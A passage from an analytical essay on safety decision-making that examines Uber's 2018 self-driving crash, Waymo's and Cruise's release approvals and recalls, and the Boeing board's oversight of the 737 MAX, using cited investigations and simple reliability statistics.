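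The Volvo also came with emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British organization, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy on a test track.

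Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, but it relied almost entirely on the cars' human operators to avoid hitting them. It used motorized dummies to train operators for this situation, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

### One operator instead of two

Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the center console, where the phone was. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked back up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

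She had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to pay too little attention to an automated system because it rarely fails. Researchers have found the effect in settings including air traffic control and simulated industrial plants. As developers improve the software, operators have less reason to watch it. J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, told CityLab (2018) that some older systems were safer in one respect, because they failed often enough to keep drivers alert. A former Uber operator said he could go an hour or two without taking over. Shifts lasted eight to ten hours, often on the same loop.

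Uber originally put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat alongside and recorded events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet that made recording simpler. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test vehicles. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* points out that the same staff could now log twice as many miles. Fortune (2018), citing the New York Times, reported that Uber made the change despite safety concerns inside the company.

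Uber defended the change by saying that the second person had only taken notes and had never been responsible for safety. That may have been true of the job description, but a former operator told CityLab that his partners also watched the sidewalks for people about to step out. A second person in the car would also have made it harder for the operator to watch television. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person took away a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do, including tasks that required looking away from the road.

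Uber could have compensated by checking on its operators. Every car had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. Managers couldn't tell from such selective checks how common the problem was, but they could see that the rule alone wasn't working. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's video before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

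ATG had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. It did have a technical System Safety team, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. But the head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was responsible both for managing the risks of road testing and for keeping the tests running.

### What managers measured

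Miles driven were the most visible measure of progress. Uber's cars had covered 1 million miles by September 2017 and 2 million by December, and they drove the next million even faster, according to company documents reported by the New York Times and cited by CityLab. But the total counts easy miles the same as difficult ones. Uber later conceded that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives", according to a November 2018 investigation by Business Insider. If managers focus on uninterrupted miles, an operator may hesitate to take control. Uber set no mileage goals for individual operators, but one told CityLab that some managers had pressed him to cover more distance and skip breaks.

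Managers also tracked miles per intervention, the average distance a car drove before the operator had to take over. In one week of March 2017, the average was 0.67 miles on a loop in Tempe. A year later, according to *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018), Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles in Arizona, while Waymo reported nearly 5,600 in California. The companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but a gap that large suggests Uber was far behind.

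An operator who has to intervene only every 13 miles may lose attention in between, yet must be extremely reliable. At the pace the car in the crash drove its loop, 13 miles takes about 27 minutes. Suppose that one intervention in a thousand prevents a death, a figure invented for this example. Without an operator, the cars would then kill someone about every 13,000 miles. To match human drivers' rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles, operators could miss only about one in 7,700 of the interventions needed to prevent a death. If the cars needed an intervention only every 5,600 miles, operators could miss about one in 18 under the same assumption.

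Uber told CityLab that miles per intervention did not measure the overall safety of its testing. Uber was right, partly because a developer can easily improve the number without making the car safer. The NTSB notes that in California, where companies must report how often their systems disengage, a developer could report fewer disengagements by setting its software to stay engaged in riskier situations.

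Ride comfort was another measure. Uber used the term "bad experience" for hard braking, jerking or other behavior that might startle a passenger. Business Insider reports that in November 2017 a product document set a limit of one bad experience per ride for a demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

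The timing suggests that comfort influenced the decision, but in the email the engineers gave safety as the reason, arguing that a sudden maneuver could itself cause a crash if other drivers weren't paying attention. Uber later gave the NTSB a similar explanation, and both motives may have played a part. A comfort target is still risky for immature software, because it penalizes braking for an object that isn't there but not failing to detect a pedestrian who steps back before being hit.

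Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was due to visit Arizona in April 2018, 12 News reported. According to a New York Times passage quoted by Boing Boing (2018), he had considered closing the self-driving unit, and the local team saw the visit as a critical chance to show progress and wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. Employees told Business Insider that the unit's leaders feared for their well-paid jobs and reputations if the project ended. Some staff also earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said only a few people had received these bonuses and that it had since abolished them.

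### Robbie Miller's warning

Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck program, emailed executives and lawyers on March 13, five days before the crash. He wrote that cars in the fleet had been damaged on almost half the days in February, and that one collision per 15,000 miles was too many, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He blamed both the technology and the operators, and recommended returning to two people per car. The Information, a technology news site, published the email and checked its claims with current and former employees, according to Corbett's *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (2018).

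Miller also described accidents that Uber had been slow to investigate, including one in which a car drove on a sidewalk, according to Smart Cities Dive. After a near-crash in November 2017, he had written a report and urged the team to investigate. He was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time", Packt reports. The November incident is the stronger evidence against Uber because four months was enough time to investigate a near-crash. Five days gave executives little time to reorganize a testing program, although they could have grounded the cars.

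Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with Uber's records. One collision every 15,000 miles would mean about 200 in 3 million miles, but the records listed 37 crashes and incidents from September 2016 until the fatal crash. That list covers only cars driving in autonomous mode, so Miller may have included damage during manual driving or in the depot. The public evidence doesn't show which count better reflects the danger.

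The NTSB's final report does not mention Miller's email, the 13-mile target or the planned ride for Khosrowshahi. Its findings about staffing, supervision and the car's design are based on recorded data, company documents and interviews. The evidence about managers' motives comes mainly from leaked documents and unnamed employees, some of whom were clearly unhappy with their bosses. This evidence makes pressure from the demonstration plausible, but the NTSB did not establish that such pressure led Uber to suppress braking or remove the second operator.

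### The rule of three

None of these measures could show that the cars were unlikely to kill anyone. The rule of three, the 3/*n* limit introduced earlier, shows how little Uber's mileage could prove.

Let *p* be the probability of a fatal crash in any one mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The upper limit for *p* is the value at which a fleet would have a 5 percent chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash, since any higher value would make that chance smaller. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, the limit is at *np* = 3, or *p* = 3/*n*.

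| Miles without a fatal crash | Highest rate compatible with the record, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 300 |
| 2 million | 150 |
| 3 million | 100 |
| 30 million | 10 |
| 300 million | 1 |

Uber's test cars had driven roughly 3 million miles by the time of the crash. Even if there had been no deaths in that distance, Uber could have ruled out only a fatality rate more than about 100 times that of human drivers. To show that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers, it needed 300 million miles without a death, which would have taken 75 years at its late-2017 pace of around a million miles every three months.

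One death in 3 million miles is also weak evidence of the true rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 190 deaths per 100 million miles, so the crash alone doesn't prove that Uber's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have had about a 3 percent chance of at least one death over that distance. Investigators' findings about the car's design and the company's supervision are stronger evidence against Uber.

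The mileage also measured the software and its operators together. Uber had driven most of its first million miles with two people in each car, so those miles were little evidence of the risk with one person. Similarly, a record without deaths while operators were on board cannot show that the software would be safe without them.

A company in this position has to judge readiness by other evidence. It can test on a closed track whether the software recognizes a pedestrian crossing at night, check whether operators respond to staged failures, and use simulation to estimate what would have happened if operators hadn't intervened. Waymo and Cruise later weighed several kinds of evidence together in their approvals. After the crash, Uber's internal audit recommended consistently requiring cars to pass a set of track tests before they went on the road, which suggests that this requirement had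 been missing or easy to skip. Engineers told Business Insider that simulation had been "almost nonexistent". Miller, by then the safety chief at another company, argued in 2019 that driving to accumulate miles did little except endanger the public (The Truth About Cars, *Uber Whistleblower*, 2019).

### The restart in December 2018

Uber stopped all road tests after the crash and commissioned an internal and an external review. It resumed testing on December 20, 2018, but only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, without passengers and at no more than 25 miles an hour, down from the old limit of 45. Every car again had two people on board, and no one could spend more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat. If the person in that seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

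Uber also changed the software. It could now predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber removed the one-second suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority.

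According to Uber's simulation, the September 2018 software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact and avoided Herzberg. That is only modest evidence of readiness, because the engineers already knew which situation they had to fix. But the changes show that the technical obstacles to keeping Volvo's braking system on could be solved within nine months. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it ended the suppression, but it had tested this only at low speed.

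The organizational changes were slower. Uber created a safety department separate from the development and testing teams and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. It expected a full safety management system, a formal company-wide process for finding and controlling risks, to take four or five years. In August 2020 it promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). That December it agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, a competitor. Some of the earlier pressure had remained after the crash. In September 2018, before testing resumed, senior managers heard that the unit had to stage a highly public demonstration by 2019, according to documents that Business Insider saw.

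### Blaming the operator or the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It also cited contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to address automation complacency, as well as Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lack of oversight. NTSB investigations do not assign fault or legal liability, so these findings do not rank the parties by guilt.

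Many Uber employees blamed the operator, Business Insider reported, and the two former operators who spoke to CityLab also thought she bore much of the responsibility. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a post on Brad Templeton's blog, argues that every prototype makes dangerous mistakes, so the main fault was the lack of a good operator and a good protocol for operators, and the software's weaknesses were secondary. This is a sound argument about testing, but it puts much of the blame back on Uber, which chose the operators and wrote the protocol. Khosrowshahi told staff that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

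The operator broke a clear rule, and she could probably have prevented the death by following it. But Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone and had already caught 18 people using their phones, so it could expect others to do the same. Only the company could decide how much safety would depend on one person's attention. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the sequence of events predictable "except for the exact time and place". That is easier to say in hindsight, but Uber had the phone violations on file before the crash, and research on automation complacency was decades old.

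Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 they charged only the operator, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

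## Combining the evidence: Waymo's and Cruise's approvals

A company that judges readiness by several kinds of evidence must combine them into one decision, even when they conflict. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, published in 2025, describes in unusual detail how the company does this. According to the paper, Waymo carries out the same kind of review before it releases safety-relevant software updates, enters new areas or introduces a new type of vehicle.

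### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò and colleagues list twelve acceptance criteria. Some concern how the cars are likely to drive, and others concern whether the engineers have finished their work.

| What Waymo measures | Criteria | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and injuries | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk; interactions with vulnerable road users; high-severity assessment | Real and simulated conflicts, often compared with human driving |
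| Conduct in traffic | Impeded progress; compliance with the rules of the road | Rates of improper stops, stranded cars and broken traffic rules |
| Completeness of the engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation; conservative severity estimates; risk management | Finished analyses, passed requirements and a list of open faults |
| Performance in service | Field safety | Continuous monitoring, with the option of suspending the service |

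In collision avoidance testing, Waymo presents the software with conflicts that another road user starts. It compares the results with a benchmark, such as a model of a sober, attentive driver. Each group of scenarios has a minimum score, which depends on how often the software collides and how badly people would probably be hurt.

Predicted collision risk is a broader estimate that combines actual collisions and near misses with simulations of how events could have turned out. Engineers calculate collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compare these rates with those of human drivers and earlier releases.

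An average rate can hide a rare but deadly weakness, so Waymo also keeps a list of scenarios with a high potential for injury. The company tracks how well the software handles them and how often engineers discover new ones. If engineers keep finding more, the list is probably far from complete.

Under the engineering criteria, engineers rate each software bug by the worst outcome it could plausibly cause. Any risk that remains above "very low" after they try to reduce it becomes an "escalated issue", which someone must review and approve by a deadline.

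### From methodology owners to the Safety Board

Every criterion has a methodology owner, an expert responsible for its tests. Before each review cycle, the owners propose targets, such as the highest acceptable rate of stranded cars. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff turns the proposals into a recommendation. The Safety Board, which is accountable for the whole process, then approves or changes the targets.

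The same people also review a release once it is ready. Each owner writes a report on it and presents the findings, the steering committee drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. At the same time, other reviewers check whether Waymo's operations staff can support the release and respond to incidents.

The Board can cap mileage, exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, set how quickly the software spreads through the fleet, and divide the permitted miles unevenly among cities. For example, it might allow driving in rain everywhere but permit fewer miles in a city where downpours are hard to predict. Staff then monitor the cars to see whether they perform as the approvers expected. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) had already described this step.

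A separate team of safety specialists writes Waymo's safety case. The team did not design or run the twelve methods, and its job is to document and challenge the approval process as a whole. The methodology owners check the team's work for factual errors, and another reviewer looks for bias. All of these people work within Waymo.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a release changes how the cars predict other road users' movements and lets them drive in dense fog. Before testing, the Board sets maximums of 1.5 injury crashes per million miles (half the human rate on the same streets) and two strandings per 10,000 miles. The predicted injury crash rate from the tests is 1.0 per million miles, well within the limit. The predicted stranding rate is one per 10,000 miles in clear weather but five in dense fog. Engineers are still working on an escalated issue in which the cars sometimes creep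 forward when a delivery van blocks a narrow street.

The owners of the collision criteria report that the release has met their targets, while the owner of the impeded-progress criterion reports a failure in fog. The steering committee recommends approving the release except in dense fog. The Board agrees, and also keeps the cars out of one district with many narrow streets until the engineers resolve the open issue. Only 5 percent of the fleet receives the software in the first week. The Board has dealt with each bad result by excluding the conditions that produced it, and nobody has calculated an overall score. Excluding conditions works only for weaknesses that the tests have found.

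### Judgment instead of a formula

Favarò and colleagues describe this weighing as a "qualitative aggregation" of risk. No criterion takes formal priority over the others, and a failure on one does not automatically block a release.

A statistical argument supports this flexibility. Suppose a sound release has a 5 percent chance of failing each of the 12 criteria because of random variation in the tests. If these variations were independent and a single failure blocked a release, the company would reject about 46 percent of its sound releases (1 − 0.95¹²). Managers would soon want looser targets. A weighted average would avoid that problem, but a release that ran red lights could then pass because it stranded fewer passengers.

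Judgment avoids both mistakes, but it lets managers who want to release a product explain away a failure. A company could reduce that risk by making a few criteria absolute and requiring written reasons for overriding any of the others. Favarò and colleagues describe no such rule.

They leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators need to agree on what to measure before they can agree on minimum values. That is a reasonable argument against proposing an industry standard now, but Waymo could still publish the values it uses. Publishing them would show whether the Board had relaxed a target between review cycles. Fixing targets in advance offers less protection when the same Board approves both the targets and the release.

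### The school bus recall

A faulty release in 2025 is a better test of Waymo's process than the company's own description of it. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it could wrongly treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, causing the car to drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

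Waymo reported the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency responsible for vehicle safety and recalls. Most of the dates below come from that filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The date the federal investigation began comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

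| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Date of the software release that introduced the fault |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| September 22 | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 miles an hour and then passes a school bus |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders an urgent fix |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
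| December 2 | The Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |

The review before release missed the fault, although compliance with traffic law is one of the twelve criteria. Waymo doesn't explain why in its filing. The avoidance feature had not caused this problem before, so engineers may have tested the new prediction method without checking how it would interact with the old feature around school buses.

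Waymo's monitoring caught the first case without being prompted by a citation, but the company recognized the case's significance only later. Waymo took 38 days to order the urgent fix and 56 to finish installing it. The fault first appeared in the August release, so Waymo might have been able to return to the previous version in the meantime, or else keep its cars away from school buses. Its chronology mentions neither step. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

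The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. On November 24, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to. By then, the district had documented 19 violations.

Waymo believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin school officials had cited at least three incidents after the update was fully installed.

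Another case, on January 12, 2026, had a different cause. A Waymo with no passengers stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The preliminary account suggests that the assistant erred after the software had correctly decided to stop. Waymo includes remote assistance in its safety analyses, so wrong answers were within the scope of its approval process.

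Five human drivers passed the same bus, which lends some support to Waymo's point that people often break this law. But the comparison is a weak defense for a car that had already stopped and only needed to wait. When the Safety Board met on December 2, it considered how often people pass school buses illegally and still chose a recall.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the problem. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The vehicles' driving may have improved, but schools were closed for part of that period and not every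 violation leads to a citation.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That would be a reduction of about 92 percent. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can gather useful evidence about them much sooner. If the comparison is fair, it is good evidence that the releases Waymo approved were, on average, safer for pedestrians than human driving.

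It is weaker evidence about the next release, or about situations too rare to affect an average. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't raise the injury rate, even if it puts children in serious danger.

Averages also conceal failures that affect many cars at once. A fleet could meet an annual target for strandings per mile and still block streets across a city on a single day. On December 22, 2025, many Waymos blocked streets in San Francisco during a power outage, and the company had to suspend service temporarily, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

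The federal investigation in that article concerns a Waymo that hit a child near a school. Billy Riggs, a management professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymos obey speed limits in school zones, unlike many human drivers. He also criticized how open the company has been about its data. Waymo's safety claims may be correct, but outsiders need the data to check them.

### How Cruise expanded in San Francisco

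*How safe are Cruise robotaxis?* (Wessling, 2022) summarizes a 2022 safety report in which Cruise described an approval process much like Waymo's. Cruise first released software to cars with a test operator on board, then used a separate process to release it to driverless cars. Both processes involved simulation, closed-course and road tests, and meetings where managers decided whether to approve the release. Cruise started in easier conditions and planned to move to harder ones as it met its performance targets.

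Cruise also had an Independent Safety Review Board of four outside experts. The board was formally more independent than the internal reviewers in Waymo's account, but Wessling doesn't say whether it could block a release.

Cruise's permit filings show how it expanded in practice. In 2021 it applied to deploy 30 cars, according to San Francisco's transportation agency (SFMTA, 2021). In June 2022 it began charging for driverless rides at night in part of the city. It extended free night rides to nearly 70 percent of San Francisco in August and to almost the whole city in November, when it also began daytime rides for its own staff. On December 16, Cruise (2022) asked to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour, starting with 100 cars.

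These steps fit the gradual approach Cruise had described, but the company planned to expand before it had much driverless experience. It asked the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to approve the larger area and longer hours in March 2022, before its first paid driverless ride. By December its cars had driven a little over 600,000 miles without a driver. Even with no deaths over that distance, the rule of three would exclude only fatality rates above about 500 per 100 million miles.

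On June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car collided with another vehicle. Cruise later recalled the software on 80 cars, as recorded in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072*. According to Cruise, in rare circumstances the software could fail to predict or react adequately to a speeding driver who suddenly left the correct lane while the Cruise car was turning left across traffic. The company had updated all 80 cars by July 6.

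On December 12, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard or stopped and blocked the road. The DMV approved the expansion three days later. NHTSA gathered data from Cruise and five other operators and eventually closed the case with a recall, according to NHTSA's *PE22014 Close Resume*.

### What the regulators checked

Cruise also needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. San Francisco objected. Callers to 911 had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and the end of December 2022, most of them involving Cruise. City officials also described cars that had obstructed a fire vehicle and driven over a fire hose. They wanted the commission to set measures of readiness, keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and let the fleet grow only in fixed steps.

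The commission approved the expansion on August 10, 2023, without any of these limits. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) states that the commission's rules set no performance threshold for a permit and that the DMV was responsible for judging whether the cars could drive safely. The commission's review focused on Cruise's passenger safety plan, which covered matters such as how passengers would find the right car, contact staff and get out safely. The commission set no maximum fleet size but expected Cruise to be "thoughtful" in its operations.

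San Francisco had also calculated that Cruise's rate of injury crashes was much higher than the average human driver's. The commission rejected the analysis because it relied on only about 790,000 miles and did not adjust for road type. Those objections were sound, but they applied equally to the commission's own statement that Cruise had "a good safety record", which also rested on too little driving to support a confident conclusion.

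Waymo's Safety Board decides on mileage caps, excluded conditions and the pace of a rollout. The commission left most of these choices to Cruise, so the safety of Cruise's expansion depended heavily on the company's internal approvals.

### Children and excavations

In November 2023 The Intercept published Sam Biddle's article *Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children*, which reported on internal Cruise safety assessments and chat messages. According to the documents, employees worried that the cars might not take extra care around children. After one set of simulations, they could not rule out that a driverless car would have hit a child. In another test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it with a side mirror at 28 miles an hour.

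The cars also had difficulty detecting large holes in the road. Cruise estimated that, with its fleet at the time, a car would drive into an empty construction pit about once a year and into one with people in it about once every four years. If the risk per mile stayed the same, a fleet driving three times as far would have a car drive into an occupied pit about every 16 months. Cruise replied that its driverless cars had performed better than a human benchmark.

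That reply could be true without settling the matter, because a fleet can have fewer crashes than human drivers overall and still pose an unusual danger to children or road workers. Waymo assesses high-severity scenarios separately for this reason. The documents are also incomplete evidence, because they show that Cruise's staff looked for serious hazards and found some, but a test that exposes a weakness doesn't show how often it would cause harm in traffic.

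Cruise had publicly described a process in which good results in easier conditions would justify moving to harder ones. If The Intercept's account is right, however, Cruise sought and accepted permission for a much larger service while its own staff were warning of serious unresolved hazards. According to Cruise, the company announced the position of chief safety officer, reporting directly to the chief executive, only after the October 2023 crash.

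In the main investigation of that crash, a law firm reviewed about 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But as Luu notes in *Cruise report*, the firm's assignment did not include Cruise's safety processes. Its report therefore can't establish whether the people who approved the expansion had seen the estimates about construction pits or the test results on children.

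## Informing the board: Boeing's directors

The public record on Boeing, unlike the one on Cruise, covers the board of directors, because stockholders sued the directors after the 737 MAX crashes. Delaware law let the stockholders inspect company records before suing, and Boeing gave them more than 44,100 documents.

Zurn (2021) used those documents in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* to decide whether the suit could go ahead. Morgan Zurn is a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over the management of companies. Because she was ruling on the directors' request to dismiss the case, she took the stockholders' specific allegations as true. The two sides then settled without a trial, so the directors never gave their account in court. The emails and presentations Zurn quotes are good evidence of what managers told the board. Her conclusions about what directors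 failed to ask are less certain, because they rest partly on what the minutes leave out.

### The 2011 approval

In June 2011 Jim Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business, made the case to the board for putting larger engines on the existing 737. He emphasized fuel savings, lower costs and a faster schedule. The board approved the project in August. Directors asked about the choice of engines, who would run the program, the slack in the schedule and the performance penalties in customer contracts. According to three people who were present, no director asked how the larger engines might affect safety. The board then authorized the chief executive, James McNerney, to settle the final specifications, build the aircraft and deliver it without coming back to the board.

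Directors could hardly have discovered MCAS by asking about safety that August, because engineers added it later. The board's decision to hand over all further authority mattered more. Boeing strengthened MCAS in 2016 and delivered the first aircraft in 2017, but the board had not scheduled a review of the safety evidence before release. It received updates on certification, but Zurn inferred that directors used them mainly to follow the schedule and expected revenue. At the hearing, the defendants' lawyer conceded that nothing in the record suggested anyone had briefed the board on MCAS before the first crash. This concession is stronger evidence than the stockholders' allegations because it came from the directors' own side.

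A briefing on MCAS might not have helped the directors much. Even the program's chief project engineer did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, and a 2016 presentation would probably have repeated the system's mild hazard rating. The directors would have learned more by asking which hazard ratings depended on pilots reacting in time and what tests supported that assumption.

### Five committees and a Safety Review Board

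From 2011 until August 2019 the board had five standing committees, which dealt with audit, finance, compensation, special programs, and governance and nominations. None of their charters mentioned airplane safety. The Audit Committee was responsible for risk in general and reviewed a list of the company's main risks every year, but the list mostly concerned production and finance. In board papers, "safety" often referred to factory injuries. A director who retired in 2011 said the "board doesn't have any tools to oversee" the safety of the aircraft.

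Boeing's main internal process for safety concerns was the Safety Review Board, which had no connection to the board of directors. Middle managers, such as the chief pilot and the chief project engineer, handled the concerns, and no procedure required them to tell the directors.

Some warnings reached senior managers. In July 2018 Boeing's test department wrote to executives about "considerable pressure" on the MAX program and a loss of experience among the pilots who flew newly built aircraft, which it said was eroding safety margins. The employee relations director forwarded the letter to the chief engineer, Greg Hyslop, but described it mainly as a request for better pay and benefits. That summer, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing airplane. He told the head of the 737 program that he had seen the military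 shut down operations over lesser safety problems, and the program head replied that "the military isn't a profit making organization".

According to the stockholders, none of these complaints reached the board. They were about production rather than flight software, so the board might not have prevented either crash by hearing them. But the board had set a target of 57 aircraft a month when the factory was delivering about 39, and directors would have learned from the complaints how that target was affecting the people who had to meet it.

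### What directors heard between the crashes

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | The Lion Air crash kills 189 people |
| November 5 | Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive and chairman, first emails the directors about it |
| November 7 | The FAA orders airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual |
| November 12 | *The Wall Street Journal* reports that Boeing withheld information about the new flight controls |
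| November 23 | The board holds its first call about the crash; attendance is optional |
| December 16–17 | The board holds a regular meeting |
| February 25, 2019 | The board decides to postpone any investigation of its own |
| March 10 | The Ethiopian Airlines crash kills 157 people |
| March 13 | The FAA grounds the MAX |

Muilenburg's first email to the board was half a page long. It mentioned a damaged airspeed indicator and gave Boeing's view that the fleet was safe. It did not mention MCAS, which Boeing started revising within days of the flight recorder's recovery.

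The press gave directors their first serious challenge to that view. The day after the *Journal* article, Arthur Collins, a director, forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg and wrote that he was sure Muilenburg would brief the board. David Calhoun, the lead director, advised Muilenburg to write to the directors. Muilenburg sent a memo that day, calling the claim that Boeing had withheld information "categorically false".

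The coverage got directors an answer, but it came from the head of the company under criticism, and Zurn found no sign that any director asked for more written information. The coverage also drew attention to Boeing's image. Kenneth Duberstein, a lobbyist and former lead director, wrote to Muilenburg that the "press is terrible" and urged a more aggressive response to concerns about production, deliveries and the crash. Muilenburg replied that he was working on public, government and investor relations and trying to counter criticism from pilots, who he suggested wanted higher pay. Any director could have asked a Boeing engineer directly whether one bad sensor could set off MCAS.

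No minutes exist for the optional call on November 23, but management's talking points survive. In them, management explained MCAS, acknowledged that faulty sensor data had contributed to the crash, and described a coming software update as a "further safety enhancement". The talking points also included the acting FAA head's view that the aircraft was safe. If Muilenburg followed them, directors knew the essential facts within four weeks of the crash. The FAA head's view gave directors one good reason not to worry, but they also knew enough to ask why a safe aircraft needed new software.

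The board set aside five minutes of its two-day December meeting for a legal memo that covered Lion Air among other matters. It set aside another five for eight "watch items", including the effect of factory and supplier problems on MAX deliveries. Muilenburg's January update mentioned the accident investigation in one paragraph. His February update did not mention the crash, but noted that Boeing's share price had reached a record.

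On February 25, after a report from the general counsel, Michael Luttig, the board decided not to investigate until regulators had finished, unless it later judged an internal investigation appropriate. The aircraft were still carrying passengers, so the board was postponing a safety question, though a company facing lawsuits may have good legal reasons to wait. That same month, Boeing gave the Justice Department messages in which Mark Forkner, a technical pilot, wrote about unknowingly lying to regulators. Muilenburg and Luttig learned of the messages in early 2019, but Boeing did not give them to the FAA until October.

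### The FAA's crash estimate

On December 3, 2018, the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The estimate assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and, as FlightGlobal reported, that 1 percent of crews would fail to carry out the FAA's November instructions.

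The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so the risk until then is more relevant than the risk over 30 years. The same assumptions give a rough estimate. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft would fly about 230 aircraft-years in seven months, which implies about a 2 percent chance of another fatal crash before the fix.

That is much less alarming than 15 crashes, but at 3,000 flight hours a year it is still about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. It also depends on 99 of 100 crews responding correctly. If one crew in ten failed, the chance would exceed 20 percent. Boeing's 2012 simulator test was a reason to doubt the agency's figure, but the FAA apparently never heard about it.

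Zurn instead writes that the FAA expected a fatal crash every two to three years from the fleet already in service. At that rate, the chance of a crash before July would have been around 20 percent. Her narrative also suggests that the FAA made the estimate soon after the crash. The House committee cites the FAA document directly, so it is the better source for the date and the assumptions.

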